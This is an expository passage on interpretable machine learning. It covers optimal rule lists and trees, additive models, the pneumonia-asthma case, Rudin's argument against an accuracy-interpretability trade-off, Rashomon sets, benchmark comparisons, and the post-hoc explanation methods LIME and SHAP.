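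1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, and it shows how sex affects the prediction, which Eric Loomis could not find out about COMPAS. Being male counts against people only if they are aged 18 to 20. A defence lawyer could object, for example, that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

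CORELS minimises the share of training cases that its rule list misclassifies, plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

CORELS builds lists from the top down and abandons any that cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. Another list begins with two rules that misclassify 35% of all cases. Its total can't be lower than 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, because later rules never apply to cases the first two have classified, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with those two rules. It also drops any rule that applies to fewer than 1% of cases, since such a rule would reduce the error by less than the 0.01 penalty it adds. Rudin says that checking every list could take until the end of the universe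 even for a fairly small data set, but CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

Decision trees are harder to optimise because there are many more possible trees. Since the 1980s, most programs have chosen the most useful question first, then the best question for each branch in turn, without revising earlier choices. This method can miss good trees. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Asking about only one of the conditions doesn't help predict default, so a program that picks one question at a time may start with an irrelevant question.

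*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which chooses all the questions in a tree together. It minimises error plus a penalty for each leaf, which is an end point of the tree. Every question splits the cases into two groups, and finding the best tree for each group is a smaller version of the original problem. Different sequences of questions often produce the same group, so GOSDT stores its results and solves each smaller problem only once. It also discards branches that cannot lead to the best tree, much as CORELS does. On a standard test data set called Monk 2, GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 73% of new cases correctly, compared with 16 leaves and 69% for a tree from a traditional program.

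The extra searching takes time, especially with numerical variables. For age, the program has to test whether someone is over 30, over 31, over 32 and so on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reported in 2021 that the best such methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a faster version of GOSDT that first trains a collection of trees too large for anyone to read, then uses it to guess where to search for a single readable tree.

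### Curves that add up

Rule lists and points scores can only treat a variable such as age in steps. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve instead and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability p that a patient dies. The function g converts this probability to a scale where effects can be added, usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The term b is the baseline, and each f is a curve showing how much one input variable raises or lowers the total.

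Suppose b is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If being 80 adds 0.7 and having asthma subtracts 0.3, the total is −1.8 and the risk is 14%. The same patient without asthma would have a total of −1.5 and a risk of 18%.

Explainable Boosting Machines are a modern version of these models. They minimise the same kind of error as RiskSLIM, but without a penalty for extra variables. Training begins with a flat curve for each variable. The program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one variable, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It then does the same for the next variable and cycles through them all, often thousands of times, until the error on a separate set of cases stops falling. All the trees for age add up to a single graph, which people can read without looking at the trees. Some versions also include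 charts for pairs of variables.

With 50 variables, few people would want to do the sum by hand, but a doctor can still judge whether each graph makes sense. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable even if it is no longer simulatable.

### The asthma problem in pneumonia care

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the study, explains that it aimed to sort patients by risk, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. About 10% of pneumonia patients died.

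The researchers compared several methods, including neural networks, logistic regression and a program that learned rules. One rule the program learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying matched the records. Hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care because of the danger, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The problem was the plan for using the model, because if the hospital sent patients with asthma home as low-risk, they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

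Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have corrected the asthma pattern once they knew about it, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

A neural network trained on these records would probably have learned the same pattern, and the usual test on patients left out of training would not have exposed it. The patients with asthma in that test had also received intensive care, and most of them would have survived, so the test would have counted the network's predictions of survival as successes. A researcher could have changed the asthma entry for some patients and watched the predicted risk fall, but only after thinking to check asthma.

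Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data, and one of its graphs plainly showed the asthma effect. Other researchers have since found other oddities in such models. *GAM Changer* (2021), which used data on 14,199 patients, reports that the predicted risk of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. After 100, it falls to about the level of someone 30 years younger. Neither change is likely to reflect how the body ages. Doctors may have treated the oldest patients differently, or there may have been too few of them for the model to learn from.

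Researchers disagree about what to do after finding such a pattern. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing the graphs by hand, and uses it to give patients with asthma an average risk and smooth out the jump between ages 81 and 87. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that such edits don't fix the real mistake. The model predicted whether patients would survive with normal hospital care, but doctors wanted to know whether they would survive at home. The original researchers had assumed the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients.

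This objection is sound. An average risk for asthma is only a guess, and editing a graph cannot reveal what would have happened to patients whom nobody sent home. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable for how soon each patient received treatment, after which the model would probably show asthma raising the risk. This would improve the model, but only if the hospital had recorded that information. Still, people found the mistake by reading the model. It helped that every doctor knows asthma is dangerous. A misleading pattern in an obscure blood test might have gone unnoticed on the same kind of graph.

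### When simple models are hard to read

*The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on KDnuggets, is an early version of Lipton's argument that linear models can be unreadable too. It describes a hypothetical logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of input variables. A program could list the variables that contributed most to a patient's result, such as sugar intake and body mass index. With a million variables, as in some genetic research, that list might leave out nearly everything that mattered. Suppose 5,000 variables each shift the total by up to 0.02. The ten largest contributions add up to at most 0.2, and the other 4,990 could easily outweigh them.

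Correlated variables make the weights hard to interpret even in small models. If a bank records each customer's income in two almost identical ways, weights of 2 and 0 give practically the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3. The minus sign in the last pair does not by itself mean that a higher income counts against the customer. The same problem can occur with variables that are less closely related, as in the earlier example of vaccination and flu.

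A model's variables may also be hard to understand if engineers have heavily processed the raw data. KDnuggets asks whether people are really choosing between a simple model that uses such variables and an unreadable model that uses simple ones.

The complaint that long formulas are unreadable has little force against programs such as RiskSLIM, which limit the number of variables for that reason. But limiting a formula's length doesn't solve the problem of correlation. Ustun and Rudin found that groups of overlapping variables produce several equally good tables. The program may print a table that includes one variable and omits a closely correlated one simply because of the order in which it searched, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the omitted variable doesn't matter.

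Whether a model's inputs are obscure depends largely on the reader. Five of the six lines of 2HELPS2B describe EEG patterns that mean nothing to most patients, but a neurologist has spent years learning to recognise them. The score is readable because a trained person has already examined the EEG and answered five yes-or-no questions about it. If a neural network answered those questions instead, the table would look the same, but the hardest part of the decision would be hidden inside the network.

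### Neural networks with readable parts

Some researchers have designed neural networks whose final step people can follow. Most of this work is on images, where a points table would be useless because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

One approach compares a new image with stored examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify 200 species of bird. For each species, it stores ten small patches from training photographs, perhaps showing a striped wing or a red throat. The network converts a new photograph into lists of numbers, one for each area of the image, and measures how close each list is to those of the stored patches. A patch scores highly if any part of the new photograph is close to it. The network multiplies these similarity scores by weights and adds them up to score each species. A user can see that the network chose "cardinal"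 because one part of the photograph resembled a particular red crest.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that such networks need no separate explanation, because they show both which part of the image counted and what it was compared with. That is true of the final sum, but the layers that turn pixels into number lists are an ordinary neural network with millions of parameters, and a user can't see why two patches came out as similar. The user may assume it was the colour of the crest when it was the blurred background. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that image compression and other alterations people would barely notice can change the similarity scores, so the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's.

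Another approach is to train a network to identify features that people recognize, and then to predict the answer from those features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The first part of the network estimates ten features a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the second part predicts the grade using only those estimates. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that estimate and get a new grade. Experts must first label the training images with these features, which takes a lot of time.

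Here too, people can't read how the network gets from the X-ray to "bone spur", and the name may not be accurate. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that when the estimates are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, they can carry extra information about the final answer. A value of 0.63 for "bone spur" might then partly reflect something else in the image. Both designs still let people check part of the network's work, which an ordinary image classifier does not. Researchers have also tried to make the insides of networks easier to follow, such as by training small language models with few connections.

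### Whether readers notice mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested what people do with a readable model. They published their plans in advance, then ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model.

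The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Since the models behaved almost identically, any differences between the groups had to come from what people could see.

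People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely than people who had the black box.

The researchers had also included apartments that the model got badly wrong, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added a large sum for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who were shown the weights corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction, even though they could see the cause of the error. The researchers think these participants had too much information to deal with, so they paid less attention to the strange apartment itself.

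These results seem to conflict with the pneumonia case because people were reading the models for different purposes. The participants priced one apartment after another with the weights on the screen, and most were not property experts. Caruana's team knew the medicine and checked the whole model for problems before anyone used it. A hospital that wants the same benefit should have specialists go through each line or graph before it adopts a model. Showing the weights to a busy doctor at the bedside could make mistakes harder to spot.

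## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A hospital might accept that specialists can find mistakes by reading a model and still buy a black box because it expects the black box to be right more often. Many people in machine learning expect the same. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, illustrated a call for proposals with a graph that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the graph isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Similar diagrams still circulate. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues print one in *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, although they also write that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict.

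### What the trade-off would mean

Ruling out models can't lower the best error a program reaches on its training data. Let F be all the models the program could use, and let S be the ones among them that people can read. Then

lowest training error in S ≥ lowest training error in F

because every model in S is also in F. On the training data, the best readable model can at best tie with the best model overall.

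Lenders care about new borrowers, though, and the inequality doesn't apply to them. Suppose that people with late payments default and everyone else repays, except for 20% of borrowers who do the opposite for reasons missing from the records, such as losing a job or inheriting a house. A one-line rule that predicts default from late payments gets 20% of both old and new loans wrong. A second model memorises every old loan and predicts that each applicant will do what the most similar past borrower did. It makes no mistakes on the old loans. On new loans it is wrong whenever exactly one of the two people is an exception, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases.

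Real black boxes rarely just memorise their training data, because engineers take steps to prevent it. The dispute is over whether the best black box still makes fewer mistakes on new cases than the best readable model. The answer could depend on the task, with the black box being more accurate for photographs but not for loans.

### The case that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her argument is mainly about tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of past offences, and about decisions with serious consequences. When such data is properly prepared, she says, logistic regression and short rule lists usually do about as well as neural networks and large forests of decision trees. Adjusting the settings of one method often changes its accuracy more than switching to another method. Rudin wrote that, in her work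 on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending, she had not yet found one that needed a complete black box.

The dispute is older than her work. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, a popular method that combines many decision trees, wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that he had not run into it. Rudin (2025) retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Hoadley's models did equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 input variables, and nothing he added improved them. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman dismissed the scorecard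 as an exception.

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared black boxes with weak interpretable models. One was the linear model, which assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with age. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which an additive model can represent with a curve. The other was CART, Breiman's own decision tree program from 1984, which builds a tree one question at a time. No computer of that period could have searched for the best tree, so Breiman could not have known how accurate a small tree could be.

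Rudin's view comes from working on New York's electricity grid, where from 2007 she tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data from the 1880s. As she told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, her first black box recommended repairs that made no sense. The methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data. Fixing these faults improved accuracy much more than changing the method. A black box could also have used the corrected data, but it would not have helped the engineers find the faults.

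In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes on FICO's data.

### Many models with almost the same error

Rudin explains results like these with what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in very different ways. Many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same error. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that come close to the best one:

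{f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f\* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. Suppose the invented bank considers six models and checks them on 1,000 old loans:

| Model | Loans it gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Forest of 500 trees | 20.0% |
| Neural network | 20.3% |
| Decision tree with nine end points | 20.6% |
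| Points score with five lines | 20.8% |
| Points score with two lines | 22.5% |
| Lend to everyone | 26.0% |

If ε is one percentage point, the cutoff is 21% and the set contains the first four models, including two that people can read. If ε is half a point, the set contains only the forest and the neural network. So whether a readable model is "as good" depends partly on how small a difference the bank cares about.

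Models in the set may disagree about individuals. The forest gets 200 loans wrong and the five-line score gets 208 wrong. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree about 408 of the 1,000 borrowers. An applicant's loan could then depend on which of two almost equally accurate models the bank picked. Models in the set may also rely on different variables, as RiskSLIM's equally good tables did.

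Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of them, chosen at random, are simple, the chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones to make that chance as small.

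Readable models aren't a random sample, however, so all of them could be bad. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their example is artificial, and they also give more realistic conditions. Every complex model must have a simple one close to it, and a small change to a model must change its error only a little. A large enough cluster of good complex models then has to include a simple one. Nobody can directly check how many models would do well on all future cases, but it is easy to compare several very different methods. If they reach about the same accuracy, many models probably do well, and it is worth looking for a readable one.

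### Why noise might help simple models

Rashomon sets seem to be large for data about loans, crime and illness. Rudin's group thinks the reason is noise, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, as with the borrowers who were exceptions to the late-payment rule. Rudin told Scallan that she was frustrated by people who ignored the experiments and wanted proofs because "it's harder to argue with a mathematical proof".

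Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, set out four steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. The main proof assumes that chance flips each outcome independently and less than half the time, that error means the share of cases a model gets wrong, and that at least one model is clearly better than guessing.
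2. More variable errors allow a larger gap between error on the training data and error on new cases. This proof assumes a finite number of models and gives only an upper limit on the gap.
3. The analyst notices the gap by testing on held-out cases and switches to a simpler kind of model. This assumes an analyst who tests carefully and acts on the result.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are nearly as good as the best of their kind. The proof is for decision trees with yes-or-no variables and branches of equal length. It assumes that each end point of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, that some variables are too uninformative to make a good tree on their own, and that the number of variables stays below a limit, which is 65,536 for trees four questions deep.

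If a large fraction of the simpler models are good, an even simpler one may be among them.

The first two steps are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong when there is no noise. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, its error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of an error rate p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The limit in the second step is

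gap ≤ (2/3n) log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/δ))

where n is the number of training cases, N is the number of good models, σ² is the largest variance among them, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 1,000 cases, 10,000 good models and δ = 5%, the noise raises the limit from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

Under the same formula, the limit depends heavily on the amount of data. With a million cases, it is only 0.2 points, even with the noise. A bank with a million loans can therefore use a more complex model than a bank with a thousand, however unpredictable its borrowers are. A higher limit does not prove that the actual gap is larger.

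The fourth step compares simple models only with each other. If the best three-question tree is poor, many other three-question trees may be equally poor, and the fraction of "good" ones will be high. So the argument depends heavily on the third step, in which the analyst finds that a simpler kind of model does better on held-out cases. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that a simpler kind can do better even when a complex process produced the data, because the analyst has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

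Semenova and colleagues tested this by adding noise to four real data sets. As they flipped more outcomes, the trees that worked best on held-out cases became shallower, though a shallower tree may still be too deep to read. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets, the number of good trees generally rose. Across 19 data sets, the fraction of good models fell as the models became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these.

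### How readable models do on real tables

COMPAS is the best-known example of a complicated tool that does no better than a simple one. The three-rule CORELS list matches its accuracy in Broward County, with similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a linear formula using only age and past convictions was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

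These results are weak evidence about black-box machine learning, however. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, according to Rudin, and its workings are secret rather than too complex to read. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting reoffending, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

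*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the most extensive comparison of readable models, tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 216 real data sets. None of the methods is a black box, so the results can't show whether there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but they do show how much the choice of readable model matters. For predicting numbers, Explainable Boosting Machines did best, followed by programs that search for a short formula, while linear regression was near the bottom. A researcher who compares a neural network only with linear regression will therefore make readable models look worse than they are. For yes-or-no outcomes, the boosting machines had a slight lead and most of the other methods overlapped, as one would expect if the Rashomon sets were large.

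*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares two interpretable methods with a black box, XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the results of many decision trees. The paper scores each method from 0 to 1, giving rare outcomes as much weight as common ones.

| Task | Cases | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
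| Customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 |
| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 |

XGBoost scored highest every time, but its lead over the better of the two readable models ranged from 0.015 for credit risk to 0.19 for gestures. The second-largest gap was for forests, where half a million cases gave XGBoost plenty of detail to learn from. Both readable methods are old, and the table includes no additive model or optimised tree, so a modern readable model might have closed some of the gaps. Elhadri and colleagues also tested their own neural network. Its last step adds up patterns, which a separate program tries to describe with short rules. The network scored 0.634 on gestures, almost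 as high as XGBoost, but the program can't find a rule for every pattern.

A newer kind of black box is the tabular foundation model. Engineers train this neural network in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. They can then give it a new table of past cases, and it predicts new outcomes without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified one called TabICL so that people can read its last step. Their version, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes:

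ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

For loans, each y is 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%. Average accuracy on 55 data sets was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| TabICL, averaging 32 variations | 83.33% |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% |
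| TabICL with similar extra training and an opaque last step | 82.91% |
| KernelICL | 82.88% |
| KernelICL using only five past cases | 81.28% |

The closest comparison, between 82.91% and 82.88%, suggests that the readable last step reduced accuracy very little. But the weights behind the 82.88% were spread about as widely as in an equal average over 29% of the training cases, which would be 2,900 people in a table of 10,000 borrowers. A loan officer who wants to look at the past cases personally needs something like the five-case version, which is about 1.6 percentage points less accurate.

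Even then, only the last step is readable, because nobody can follow how the network determines which past borrowers resemble the applicant. In a small test on diabetes, Miftachov and colleagues found that the past patients KernelICL selected were especially similar in blood glucose and body mass index, two well-known risk factors. That makes the selections look sensible but doesn't explain how the network arrives at them.

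None of the 14 methods in this comparison was an additive model, and the researchers in Modena tested additive models but no foundation models. So neither study shows whether the best readable models are as accurate as the newest black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off for additive models. But Rudin first made her argument before tabular foundation models existed, and it needs a new test that compares additive models and foundation models on the same data sets.

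### Images, speech and language

Neural networks are much more accurate than other models at recognising images and speech and at working with language. Rudin agrees, and attributes this to the lack of noise in these tasks. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. When the inputs determine the answer, a complex model can keep learning finer details without mistaking chance variation for patterns.

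Noise is only part of the explanation, however. Suppose someone takes a huge collection of photographs, half of them showing chairs, and flips 20% of the labels. A network that recognises every chair now agrees with 80% of the labels. A five-line points score based on pixels, which was no better than a coin toss, still agrees with 50%, so the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 30. In general, flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ρ. One of the conditions that Semenova, Rudin and Parr set was that there be a simple model close to the complex one. Noise can't make up for the lack of such a model, and with pixels or sound waves, no short formula comes close.

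Rudin also counts language as a problem without noise, but that classification is doubtful. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and many words could follow "She opened the". These models do well despite the uncertainty because engineers train them on enormous amounts of text and no short formula over words can match them.

Researchers can make part of an image model readable without losing much accuracy. Rudin reports that networks that compare a bird with stored patches were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. As with KernelICL, though, people can follow only the final step.

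### What the comparisons leave out

Drawing DARPA's graph properly would require measuring interpretability, and researchers have no agreed way to do that. The Modena researchers counted the terms in linear formulas and the nodes in trees, but didn't try to compare the readability of a tree with that of a formula. They did find a trade-off among linear formulas, where adding squares and products of variables improved accuracy but made the formula much longer. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider trade-off as contentious and reports that, according to critics, people seldom observe it in practice, largely because nobody can measure interpretability objectively.

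The same gap makes it harder to prove Rudin right. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and optimised trees. She also wants each field to define interpretability for itself. That is sensible for a hospital, but if the definition is loose enough, someone will nearly always find an "interpretable" model that matches the black box's accuracy.

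The choice of data sets also affects the comparison. Rudin complains that journals often reject papers that report little or no improvement. This encourages researchers to leave out data sets on which their method does badly and to put less effort into tuning its rivals, so new methods look better than they are. But many public data sets favour readable models, because somebody has already turned messy records into a few meaningful columns. A hospital that starts with raw heart traces would have to do that work first. Even a small difference in accuracy can matter, since half a percentage point amounts to 5,000 decisions a year for a bank that handles a million applications.

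Even if a good readable model exists, finding it can take a lot of work. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before using RiskSLIM. In the Modena study, GOSDT produced smaller trees than the traditional program with about the same accuracy, but took roughly 100 times as long. Many organisations have nobody who knows how to build such models, and if the data are clean, training a black box is much easier. Rudin replies that the extra analyst time matters little compared with the harm a flawed model does in a court or hospital. This argument is persuasive for a tool that thousands of people will depend on, but it is weaker for a small clinic that needs a model next month.

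Rudin suggests making vendors do some of the work of comparing black boxes with interpretable models. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Her weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, since a regulator could ask for the figures without deciding exactly what counts as interpretable. It would also produce the comparisons that are missing for foundation models.

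### If the black box really is more accurate

Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but gives no explanation, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They say most of the people involved would hesitate to trust the tool. Yet among 1,000 patients, the doctor would make 150 wrong diagnoses, 130 more than the tool's 20.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because experience and careful testing showed that they worked. London thinks doctors should judge diagnostic models the same way, by whether tests show them to be accurate and reliable. He also thinks that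 insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of better care.

This is a strong argument for a tool that reads scans, as long as its error rate stays at 2%. Unlike aspirin, which is the same molecule in every hospital, a model may depend on local habits that have nothing to do with disease. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Such a model could do very well in tests at one hospital and fail at another, or at the same hospital after it buys new equipment. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would also have passed an ordinary test.

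London could answer that hospitals should keep testing their models, as Michigan's did with Epic's sepsis model. Readable models need testing too. In the Modena study, some of them, including ordinary decision trees, did worse relative to the other models when the test cases had a different mix of outcomes from the training cases. But testing reveals a fault only under the conditions that expose it, and by then patients may already have been harmed. Doctors who can read the model might find the fault before anyone uses it.

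The comparison with drugs is weaker for courts and banks. Patients can usually refuse a drug or stop taking it if it makes them ill, but defendants can't decline a risk score, and they may need to show that it is wrong in their case. A low average error rate doesn't help Glenn Rodriguez prove that one wrong answer on a form raised his score. Judges also know things that aren't in the data. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and some may not realise this.

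A bank that uses a black box can still give the kind of explanation that the EU court suggested, such as telling an applicant that a loan would have been possible with $5,000 less debt. Rudin objects that several changes might have been enough, and that the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for that person. Some applicants, for example, would find it easier to get a better-paid job than to pay off the debt. The bank could address this by listing several options.

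## Explanations added after training

A bank can tell a refused applicant that they would have been approved with $5,000 less debt. This is a post-hoc explanation, which the bank can find by running the black box again with different inputs. Several of the most common explanation methods also change the model's inputs, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a model predicts default from only two facts:

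| Has paid late | Has high debts | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

The applicant has paid late and has high debts, so the risk is 60%. The bank lends only when the risk is below 25%, so it refuses. Nobody needs help to read this model, so it is easy to check each explanation against what the model actually does.

### LIME

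Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the black box's answers near one case. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For text, LIME deletes words. For a photograph, it greys out patches.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
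4. Fit a linear formula with only a few variables to these outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The loan model has only four possible inputs. Give the applicant's own case a weight of 1, the two cases that differ in one fact a weight of ½, and the remaining case ¼. The best-fitting formula is then

risk ≈ 1.1 + 23.3 (if the person has paid late) + 33.3 (if the person has high debts)

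LIME would correctly report that the debts mattered more than the late payments. But the formula gives this applicant a risk of 57.8% instead of 60%. It also puts the effect of the debts at 33.3 points, when clearing them would lower the risk by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. A linear formula can't represent the way the two problems make each other worse.

The result also depends on the weights. If all four cases count equally, the effect of the debts is 30 points, and if nearby cases get almost all the weight, it approaches 40. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME's settings are chosen by rules of thumb. With more variables, the program has to draw its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

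LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME highlighted. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

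In another experiment, a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's word lists to choose words to delete, and the retrained models did much better on the websites. As with asthma and pneumonia, the usual test had missed the fault because the held-out cases contained the same misleading pattern. In both experiments, though, anyone could recognise the fault once they saw it.

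### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The "winnings" are the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction. The share of input variable i, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of input variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i. v(S) is the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when variable i is added to the known variables, averaged over every order in which the variables could be added.

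With two variables, both weights are ½. Suppose half of past borrowers had paid late, half had high debts, and the two facts were unrelated. The average predictions are then:

| What is known about the applicant | Average prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% |
| Has paid late | 40% |
| Has high debts | 45% |
| Both | 60% |

The shares are

late payments: ½(40 − 30) + ½(60 − 45) = 12.5 points

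high debts: ½(45 − 30) + ½(60 − 40) = 17.5 points

The shares and the average of 30 add up to exactly 60. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares that always add up this way, are zero for a missing variable, and never shrink for a variable when the model changes so that the variable contributes more.

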